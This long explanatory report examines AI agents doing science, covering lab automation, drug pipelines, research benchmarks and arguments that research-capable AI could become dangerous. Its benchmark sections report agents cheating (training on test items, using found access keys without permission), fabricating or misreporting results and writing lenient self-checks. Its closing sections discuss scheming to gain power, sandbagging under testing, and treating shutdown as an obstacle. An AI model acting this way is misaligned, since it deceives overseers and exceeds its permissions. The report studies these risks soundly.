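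In one screen involving the protein myoglobin, the agent concluded it had found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google's researchers still reviewed the sequences, checked the plans and supervised the robots, and the company calls the system a research prototype.

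A robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden chose more of its own questions. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), researchers combined a robot called Eve with language models and automated reasoning, and supplied it with a very large body of knowledge about baker's yeast. The system identified biological questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and updated its own knowledge. The university credits it with new biological discoveries. People built the system and chose to work with yeast, which is cheap and well understood. Yeast can also double in about an hour and a half, so an experiment that takes days in yeast might take months in mice.

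Automated laboratories also save time by running around the clock. A robot can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person working 40. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories that run day and night in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. The extra hours help most when handling the samples takes up most of the time. They don't speed up a culture that needs three days to grow, although a robot can start more cultures at once.

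These results are real, but they come from narrow projects with small, repeatable experiments. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but that evidence for the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. Each biomedical test is slow and costly and answers only part of the question, so an AI must learn from far fewer results than in mathematics.

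### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026, the FDA, the American drug regulator, had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. Two other AI candidates have failed, one in phase 1 trials and one in phase 2.

AI's contribution to such drugs is not always clear. AI may have found the target in the body, designed the molecule, predicted how the molecule would behave, or done all three, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Nimbus discovered zasocitinib using physics-based simulations as well as machine learning. In every case, people still had to make the drug and test it in human trials.

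The three phases of trials take from about two to more than six years in total, according to the FDA ranges the tracker uses. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third. Together, these rates mean that about 6% or 7% of drugs that start trials pass all three phases, somewhat below the 10% that Teslo cites. A handful of AI drugs is therefore too few to show whether AI has improved the odds. The AI drugs now nearing approval also come from much older software than the models of 2026, and drugs designed with those models have not had time to get through trials.

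The history of drug research gives reason for some caution. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of spending fell exponentially from 1950 to 2010 and has been roughly flat since. Over fifty years, the success rate in trials did not rise either, although molecular biology and machines that screen large collections of compounds had made early research far more powerful. Companies could test more molecules in the laboratory, but they did not get much better at predicting which would work in people. AI could change this if it improves that prediction. But Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from experiments on cells and animals, and getting enough human data to train better ones means running more trials.

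### Novices in a real laboratory

Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help beginners learn it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instructions for the tasks, and the assessors did not know which group had produced a sample.

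Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On one of these, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a modest harm or a large benefit.

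The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core set. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. The models often got technical details wrong, which a beginner might not have noticed. An expert would be better at spotting such mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps trained scientists. It also doesn't show what later models can do, such as those of late 2026, which are more than a year newer. Hong and colleagues add that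 better tools, including ones that automate laboratory work, could change AI's effect. If an agent controls a robot, as in Google's prototype, the user does not need to learn to use a pipette.

### Which delays better thinking can shorten

Suppose that a project needs n experiments in a row, and that each one takes d weeks of planning and analysis and e weeks in the laboratory. The project then lasts

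T = n × (d + e)

A project of 20 experiments run one after another, each needing two weeks of thinking and four weeks of laboratory time, takes 120 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly cuts this to 80 weeks, a 1.5-fold speed-up. If the AI also makes half of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes 40 weeks, a threefold speed-up. The 30-fold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen use as an example would leave four weeks, enough for only one experiment.

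An AI that already thinks quickly therefore has most to gain from reducing n. Some experiments fail because of avoidable mistakes, such as a contaminated sample or a missing control. Google's agent might have needed one fewer round if it had included the control from the start. Other experiments work but test something that doesn't matter. Amodei suggests that AI could design the first round of experiments so that the second can focus on the key questions. This takes a kind of judgement that METR found models were worse at than coding, so this ability may improve more slowly than their speed.

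If some of the 20 experiments do not depend on one another, a laboratory can run them at the same time. That requires more equipment and materials and may waste some of both, as the Manhattan Project did when it built several kinds of plant at once.

Shortening e is harder, because no plan changes how fast a tumour grows or concrete sets. Researchers can sometimes get an earlier answer by measuring something else, such as bone density instead of fractures in osteoporosis, and AI could help find similar markers for other diseases. But researchers first have to show that a marker predicts what happens to patients, and regulators have to accept it. For bone density this took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, unclear approval process rather than the science.

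Governments can shorten the wait for permission without AI. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and the organisers notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

Research on ageing is the extreme case, because the result that matters takes decades to appear. Amodei thinks AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but notes that we might not know by then whether it had worked.

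## How researchers test AI on research

It is hard to test whether an AI can do new science, because a question nobody has answered has no answer key. Researchers have several ways around this. Some ask a question whose answer they know and the AI does not. Some pick a goal that a program can score, such as making a piece of code run faster. Others set an open question and ask experts to judge the result. Tests with known answers or automatic scores are easy to repeat, but they leave out much of what makes research hard. Expert judgement covers more of it, but it is slow and depends on who the experts are.

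### Known answers and automatic scores

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate a published machine-learning paper from scratch. The designers and each paper's authors wrote a detailed marking scheme together, which took weeks per paper. The best agent at the time earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, PhD-level researchers earned 41% after 48 hours of work.

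METR's RE-Bench, from late 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, each scored by a program. In one of them, the agent has to use small training runs to predict how well a larger model would perform. METR also had human experts try the problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

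Those scores belong to models released in 2024. Agents have since become far better at reproducing published research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

PostTrainBench, which has more recent results, tests how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model (a language model that has only learned to predict text) into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, one high-end chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a given test. It decides for itself what data to collect and how to train. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets no starter code or human help, and its final score is an average over four base models and seven tests.

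Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, reported in March that the best agent scored 23.2% when post-training small models, while the developers' own post-trained versions of those models scored 51.1%. On a revised version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 33.8% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached 32.0%, according to Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. The base models score 7.5% without post-training, so the best agent first closed about 36% of the gap between them and the developers' versions, and now closes about 60%. Agents could eventually score higher than the developers' versions, because developers need their models to be good at everything, while an agent trains for one test at a time. An agent has already beaten one of the developers' versions on a test of using software functions.

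Training a model on similar tasks can raise such a score a lot. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice tasks of the same kind, recorded stronger models working on them, and kept 324 of the better sessions. Training a much smaller model on these sessions raised its score from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 got in the same set-up. The small model had learned one kind of job, so its score doesn't show that it had become as good a researcher as GPT-5.5. Once developers train on tasks like those in a test, a high score is weaker evidence of general research ability.

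Agents also cheat. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The benchmark's auditors ruled that agents had cheated in 11 of 90 runs, according to *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Eight of the 11 were on the test of using software functions, so how often agents cheat depends largely on whether a task makes cheating easy. On RE-Bench, one agent made its prediction about larger models without training the smaller ones it was supposed to base it on.

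Shi and colleagues also checked the claims agents made during their work against the logs. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat their best result so far. In a chip-design task, the figure was 29%. In the training contest, running the same program twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' ideas did, so the agents often mistook luck for progress. They then started 194 of 324 follow-up experiments from false improvements. An automatic score eventually reveals these errors on such tasks, but an agent working on an open question has no such score.

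A machine-scored test also stops being useful once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI says both scores are at the limit of what the tests can measure. A model that fails at small research tasks is unlikely to manage a large project, so a low score on those tasks is reassuring. A near-perfect score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model could manage a large project. METR has the same problem with its time horizons.

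AI models score further below the maximum on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in spring 2026 on AstaBench, a set of scientific tasks from the research institute Ai2, at 58.0%. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes an agent that often got 60% to 70% of the required steps right but still failed to finish the whole task.

### Asking the original authors to grade

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up or remember the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, came up with the idea, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team.

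Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first paper was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, so the AI agent had to design a detector that notices when this happens but ignores harmless changes.

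The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for experiments on rented chips, its own computer and access to the open web. It could hand work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers gave no hints about either question, but they did intervene to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and ask for a more readable draft.

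The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. One agent also found that training a model on a badly behaved style of writing, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly, a small result that interested the original authors.

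Even so, the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow, and writing so dense that they could hardly tell what the agent had found.

Much of the damage happened early. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to the detector and discarded them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it decided to argue that no detector could do better by looking inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

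The agents' own referee never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But it listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the paper on traits, noticed that the agent replaced each idea it gave up with a more limited and duller one. Neither agent started again, although each had spent less than half of its $3,000. They also forgot instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without reviewing them.

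The researchers found no significant cheating. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Both agents dropped their exciting initial claims when the evidence contradicted them.

To check that the problem wasn't specific to one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. It did better in finding a real-world dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test one properly. The experiments were again too small, and the paper again contributed nothing new.

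The test had only two questions, and an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The grades are more informative than a pass or fail would be, because neither paper came close to passing, but two empirical AI papers may not be typical of research in general. The agents also could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have made them more likely to write papers about negative results. A human researcher would normally spend months on such a paper, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, because the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number.

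### Fifteen open problems from national laboratories

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more problems by fixing the marking scheme in advance. They asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, publishable if done well, and possible on a computer alone. About half were exploratory, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. One was to find where a theory of plasma stops matching detailed simulations.

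The scientists also stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. Lee and colleagues turned these conditions into lists of specific questions, which a grading agent answered by reading the submitted paper, code and logs. A valid submission had to pass every item on honesty (its claims matched the logs), completeness (it included all the required files) and the scientist's own standard for the research. The agents being tested knew all of these conditions from the start.

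Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete. None of the 135 submissions was valid.

| Agent | Honesty items passed | Other items passed | Fully honest submissions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
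| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The honesty check failed 114 submissions. In 90, the paper did not match its code, in 85 it reported numbers that the evidence contradicted, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had never finished. Some of this may be carelessness, but it would still mislead a reader who relied on the paper.

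All-or-nothing grading is strict. An agent with an independent 83.6% chance of passing each of 20 items would pass the whole list less than 3% of the time. Some items concern paperwork, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. Under a softer rule that requires 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's research standard on four of the 15 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met it on three each. But paperwork does not explain most of the result, because 83 submissions missed scientific targets that the scientist had set.

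Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the program that launched them, and then wrote a checker based on that same program, which reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 of the 64, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but listed this as a limitation instead of fixing it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. When the same agent worked on different problems, its pass rates had no clear relation to the time it took.

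### Rediscovering findings from withheld papers

AI did best in the Station study. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the research questions from three papers that ICLR, another leading AI conference, had selected for talks. They hid the findings, turned off web access and counted how many of each paper's ten to twelve findings the agents rediscovered. The agents had no score to guide them while they worked, but the graders could check their results against the papers' findings.

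Station is a simulated research community. Six agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, choose their own directions, run experiments, and write papers that the others can read. Du and Chung added two features to stop the agents from giving up too early or drifting towards easy questions. A supervisor agent makes each of the others commit to a research plan for a minimum period. The agents also have to stop regularly and consider whether a human expert would find their work important.

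Station recovered an average of 62.7% of the findings in each of three papers. It recovered 75.8% for a paper on whether a game-playing AI forms plans, 70.4% for one on patterns in language models' outputs, and 41.9% for one on how a simple kind of neural network remembers. OpenAI's multi-agent software averaged 15.4%, and an older system, AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6% depending on the model, with matched time for experiments. Without the two added features, Station's score on the game-playing paper fell to 57.9%.

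Agents did worst on the third paper, where they had the most freedom. The first two papers came with a trained model to study, but for the third the agents had to train their own. They spent much of their effort improving the networks' memory, which was a measurable target, but the paper's main aim was to explain how the memory works. An author of the first paper also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with that paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

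Du and Chung also gave Station two questions with no hidden paper behind them. One concerned "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. The agents found that the trait passes on best when training can change the second model by a moderate amount. Other researchers independently reported the same result at around the same time. The agents also found a way to restore the effect when it had failed, which appears to be new. These are real discoveries, but people picked them out of the agents' output afterwards, so they don't show how often Station produces something worth reading.

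The gap between Station's 62.7% and the zero in *Into the Unknown* partly reflects different scoring rules. Station got credit for each finding it recovered, while *Into the Unknown* gave credit only when every condition was met. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra would score 83.6% on *Into the Unknown*, which is higher than Station's result, but the items are too different to compare the two directly.

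### Why a published paper proves little

Researchers also test AI on open questions by submitting its papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. AI Scientist-v2's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do. The same year, the main conference on computational linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system built by the company Intology, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

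Conference reviews are too noisy to show much about how well AI does research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some of the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that NeurIPS would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the reviews.

A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88%. To interpret an acceptance, readers need to know how many papers the system wrote and how many its developers submitted.

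Reviewers are also unlikely to spot the most common faults reported in *Into the Unknown*. The grading agent found mismatches between papers and code because it had the code and the logs. A volunteer reviewer with a PDF and a few hours usually can't tell whether the experiments were run as described, and NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line. Acceptance therefore becomes weaker evidence of sound research as AI gets better at writing papers that look right.

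### How AI can prove conjectures and still fail these tests

In the autumn that *Into the Unknown* appeared, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It seems odd that AI could do this but not write an acceptable follow-up to a plasma physics paper.

Being able to check the work probably explains the most. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so an agent's leniency toward its own work, which spoiled 58 of the 64 records, does much less harm when the agent writes its proof in Lean. The agent also can't settle for a vaguer goal. The agent that failed to build a better detector wrote a paper arguing that none could exist, based on six failed attempts. In mathematics, a proof that something is impossible has to meet the same standard as any other proof.

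In principle, AI reviewers could provide a similar check for ordinary research. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were right to keep rejecting the agents' drafts, which suggests that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. This is weak evidence, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. If models are better at judging research, developers could use AI reviewers to train research agents.

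The choice of question matters too. A famous conjecture states exactly what would settle it, but for a question like "Can we break a model's personality down into traits?", deciding what would count as an answer is a large part of the work. The public also hears mainly about the conjectures that AI has settled. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer before it succeeded, and companies seldom list the problems on which their models made no progress. *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, counted every attempt. Tests like this measure how reliably an agent does a task that somebody else has set, while a list of famous proofs shows what the best attempt can achieve.

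A shortage of compute explains less, at least for these runs. The agents on Claude Opus 4.8 left most of their money unspent, and longer runs in *Into the Unknown* were no better. More compute may still have mattered for the proofs, because a developer with a proof checker can launch thousands of attempts and keep whichever one passes. This approach is harder to use for open-ended papers, because someone would have to read them all.

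The models also differed. An unreleased Claude model found the 3-SAT algorithm, whereas the shadow evaluations used models publicly available in the summer of 2026. *Into the Unknown* included newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80% of the research and completeness items, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8, and was much more honest. If unreleased models are further ahead still, the published failures understate what the leading companies can do internally. But GPT-6 Astra topped several mathematics and reasoning tests and still produced no valid submission in 15 attempts, so strength at checkable problems does not fully carry over to open-ended research. Giving one of these open-ended tests to a model that has already settled a famous conjecture would show how much of the gap remains.

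### Reasons to distrust the results

A model may be capable of more than it does under the conditions of a particular test. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it made a large difference in the Station study. Systems built on the same generation of models recovered about 15% or about 63% of the findings, depending on how the software organised their work. Before the shadow evaluations, two thirds of the collaborators surveyed said that weaknesses in the software might explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve their software, including by having Claude Fable 5 revise it, but had limited success.

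A developer's safeguards can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as errors. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's ability to help with frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not use it for their test. As a result, outsiders are least able to measure research ability in some of the models where it matters most.

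Contamination, by contrast, can inflate scores, because a model may remember an answer from its training data instead of discovering it. Turning off web access does not prevent this. Station scored highest on the oldest of the three papers, which had been public since before ICLR 2025, so the models may have seen it. That could have inflated Station's score, but it would not easily explain the gap between Station and the other systems, which used some of the same models. Unpublished questions are much safer, but only until their answers are published. One of the two papers in the shadow evaluations is already public.

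The graders may be biased as well. The authors who graded the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published their reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can judge. In *Into the Unknown*, the grading agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models tested and ranked first. One of Station's two authors had co-written the paper on which it did best. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it would be better if people with different expectations and no stake in the outcome repeated the tests.

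A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. It might underperform if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions, or be more careful because it expects to be checked. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents that their work would be graded as conference submissions, partly because they think it is increasingly infeasible to hide a test from a capable model. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also knew the honesty rules, and most broke them anyway. If knowing about the test made them more careful, they would break the rules more often in ordinary use.

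The tests are also much shorter than a large scientific project. A submission to *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours on average, and the longest shadow evaluation took six days. A project that lasts years contains hundreds of paper-sized questions, and somebody has to decide which to ask, notice when an early answer was wrong and drop the work that depended on it. The agents handled these decisions badly even within a few days. A model that passed all of these tests would show that it can do the paper-sized parts, but not that it can choose and connect hundreds of them. All of the open-ended tests also ran entirely on computers, so none of the agents had to wait for cells to grow or deal with a supplier.

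## Why this ability is linked to catastrophe

Barnett and Gillen think that an AI able to do large-scale novel science will be dangerous by default because of how it has to work. Other writers worry about what people could do with such an AI even if it obeyed them perfectly, or about AI research moving too fast for anyone to test the results. These arguments don't depend on each other, and they apply at different levels of AI ability.

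### From obstacles to goals

Barnett and Gillen's argument has five steps:

1. People can specify a hard task only by its outcome.
2. To get past obstacles that nobody foresaw, an AI has to work out strategies on the spot.
3. An AI that can do this behaves as if it were pursuing outcomes.
4. Training that scores behaviour does not settle which outcomes the AI pursues.
5. The AI may therefore pursue outcomes that its developers did not intend.

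The second step is partly that handling obstacles as they arise takes less computation than preparing for every possibility. Suppose a project will meet 50 obstacles, each of which could take any of 1,000 forms. Preparing for all of them takes 50,000 strategies, while an AI that waits to see each obstacle only has to work out 50. Preparation also fails completely if an obstacle is of a kind nobody anticipated.

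When the Manhattan Project's scientists had to abandon their gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944, they still knew what result they wanted and could judge new designs by it. An AI in their position would also need a way to recognise plans that lead to the result. If it had already overcome a hundred varied obstacles this way, Barnett and Gillen would expect it to overcome the next one of similar difficulty.

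They call such an AI "approximately consequentialist". The term describes only how the AI behaves, not how it works internally. The AI does not have to pursue its goal perfectly or at all costs. People often give up on their goals, but they have still pursued them well enough to reshape the world.

### A formal definition of an outcome goal

Barnett and Gillen define an outcome goal as one whose success an observer can judge from the later state of the world, without knowing how the AI got there. In symbols,

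MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here, a stands for the AI's early actions, s for the relevant facts about the later state, and g for whether the AI achieved the goal. MI is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer learns about one thing from another. The bar means that the observer already knows s, and ε is a number close to zero.

Suppose a robot has to get a parcel to the entrance hall by noon. It is equally likely to take the lift or the stairs, and it succeeds 90% of the time by lift and 60% by stairs. Before noon, learning the route gives an observer only about 0.09 bits of information about whether the robot will succeed. Once the observer has looked in the hall, the route adds no information about success, so "get the parcel to the hall" is an outcome goal.

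If the robot now has to deliver the parcel without using the lift, an observer who sees the parcel in the hall still needs to know which way the robot came. The route now provides about 0.73 bits of further information, so this is not a pure outcome goal. Barnett and Gillen would call the ban on the lift a constraint. Once the observer knows the route, the parcel's final position gives no further information about whether the robot respected the ban.

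The definition depends on which facts count as part of the state. If the state included the lift's electronic log, an observer could read the route from it, and the ban would count as an outcome goal. Barnett and Gillen note that the definition works better if the state contains only facts relevant to the goal, so anyone applying it must already know roughly what the goal is. Even then, the definition only sorts goals into types and cannot show that a particular AI has one.

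*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some takeover arguments, suggests a practical test for whether a system has goals. Researchers treat a rat in an experiment as seeking food because this predicts its behaviour better than a list of fixed habits would. The same approach fails for an infected ant, because some of its behaviour helps it survive and some harms it. Whether an AI agent passes this test is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between tasks.

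### Why training might teach the wrong goal

If two possible versions of a model would behave identically in training, they get identical scores, even if they would behave very differently later. Barnett and Gillen describe several ways this could happen:

- An AI learns to solve puzzles, and overseers give it low scores whenever it hacks the program that checks its answers. It might learn not to hack. It might also acquire a false belief that hacking never works, and start again once it discovers the truth.
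- An AI learns to make money legally. Overseers punish it for stealing, so it acquires a filter that blocks actions resembling theft, while the goal underneath is still just to make money. Later it finds a way round the filter by paying somebody else to steal.
- An AI learns to run a factory, and influence over the employees helps. It comes to value power over people slightly for its own sake. This makes no difference until it gets a chance to gain a great deal of power.
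- An AI takes its goal from a written description at the start of each puzzle. Months into a long project, it reads some text that happens to look like such a description, and its goal changes.

An AI might also behave well in training to keep developers from changing it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates that if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to do this, there is about a 25% chance that the AIs will do it to gain power later. One of his reasons is that many goals would give an AI a motive to behave well in training, since almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power.

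Such counting arguments cannot settle which goals a model will learn. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but a method that favours simple curves will pick the same one every time. Training methods also favour some results over others, and Barnett and Gillen accept that a model is more likely to learn a goal correctly if the method favours it. The disagreement is then about whether training favours the goals that developers intend.

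Barnett and Gillen stress that one flaw is enough. If there were five possible flaws, each with an independent 20% chance of occurring, at least one would occur 67% of the time. But they give no such probabilities, and some flaws would be too slight to matter. For example, the factory manager with a mild desire for influence might be no worse than many human managers, at least while its opportunities are limited.

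The last step in the argument for catastrophe is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any ambitious goal, so Barnett and Gillen expect a misaligned AI to seek them. They assume its goals are at least as ambitious as the science people want from it. They say they are fairly confident in most of their individual claims but not in the whole chain. Even if each of the five steps were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be only 59%.

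### Splitting research into small supervised tasks

If people can divide a project into small jobs and check each one, they may not need an AI that pursues the outcome of the whole project, because they would pursue it themselves.

Barnett and Gillen answer this by imagining a research assistant that does four hours of work almost instantly and then reports back. If a researcher works 12 hours a day and wants a 30-fold speed-up, she needs 360 hours of work a day from the assistant, which is 90 tasks, or one every eight minutes. In those eight minutes she also has to understand the previous result, in a field where the results are new.

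The assistant also has to remember what it learns from one task to the next. A scientist who lost her memory every four hours could not have contributed much to the Manhattan Project, because she would have spent each session catching up. If the assistant can retain what it learns, it can also plan across tasks, and the four-hour limit no longer restricts it much.

This reply depends heavily on assuming a 30-fold speed-up. For a threefold speed-up, the same researcher needs nine tasks a day and has 80 minutes for each, which is enough to read a result properly. The memory problem has also changed since 2024, because agents now keep much of what they learn in files that people can read, although they might not do so.

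Barnett and Gillen use a proof that takes a person 12 hours as an example of work that is hard to split into small tasks. They argue that four hours in, a supervisor could not tell whether the assistant was really trying. The proof checker Lean can now verify that the steps so far are valid, but not whether they lead towards the theorem. Small supervised tasks therefore look workable for modest speed-ups and for research that people can check quickly, but much less so for a 30-fold speed-up of research whose value takes years to judge.

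### Can an AI do science the way it plays chess?

A chess program pursues checkmate skilfully but does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. Simon, a commenter on the forum version of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, argued that scientific AI could be similar. Developers could reward it for producing good science, judged by a standard that ignores the effects of its outputs on the world. He expected such an AI to solve problems directly, because predicting how the world will react to an answer is a complicated way to find one. He granted that an AI able to build a fusion rocket would be dangerous, but thought that one that only designed rockets from general principles probably would not be.

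Gillen agreed about chess and formal proofs, because people can define a solution to either without mentioning the real future. He disagreed about rockets, because a good design has to work when somebody builds it, so the AI has to consider, for example, whether the metal will fail once a factory has shaped it. For cancer, people's only definition of success is that the patient ends up alive and well.

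Gillen did see what he called a loophole, which was that an AI might optimise for an imaginary world realistic enough to test a rocket in, but separate enough that its goals there never turn into plans for the real one. Simon said this was more or less what he meant. They still disagreed about what training would produce. Simon expected the simpler solution, while Gillen thought coping with new obstacles was what mattered.

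The loophole fits an AI that only does theory better than one that runs a project. An AI that plans experiments, reads the results and orders more equipment gets new information from the real world at every step, and its plans must account for how suppliers and colleagues will react. Simon accepted that an AI doing everything in science would have to carry out real-world tasks and would be dangerous. He proposed limiting the AI to theory and leaving the experiments to people, but this would also give up much of the speed.

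*Chess bots do not have goals* goes further and argues that even a chess program isn't trying to win. After training, it gets no reward for winning. It doesn't react if its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win. This is compatible with Barnett and Gillen's claim about behaviour, since the program still steers towards checkmate whatever legal moves its opponent makes. But the example shows that a system can be very good at overcoming one kind of obstacle while not responding to others at all. The more varied the obstacles in a task, the more kinds the AI must be able to handle. An AI that can deal with a bankrupt supplier or a broken reactor might treat an order to stop as one more obstacle, unless its training has taught it to make an exception.

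### Can training teach constraints as well?

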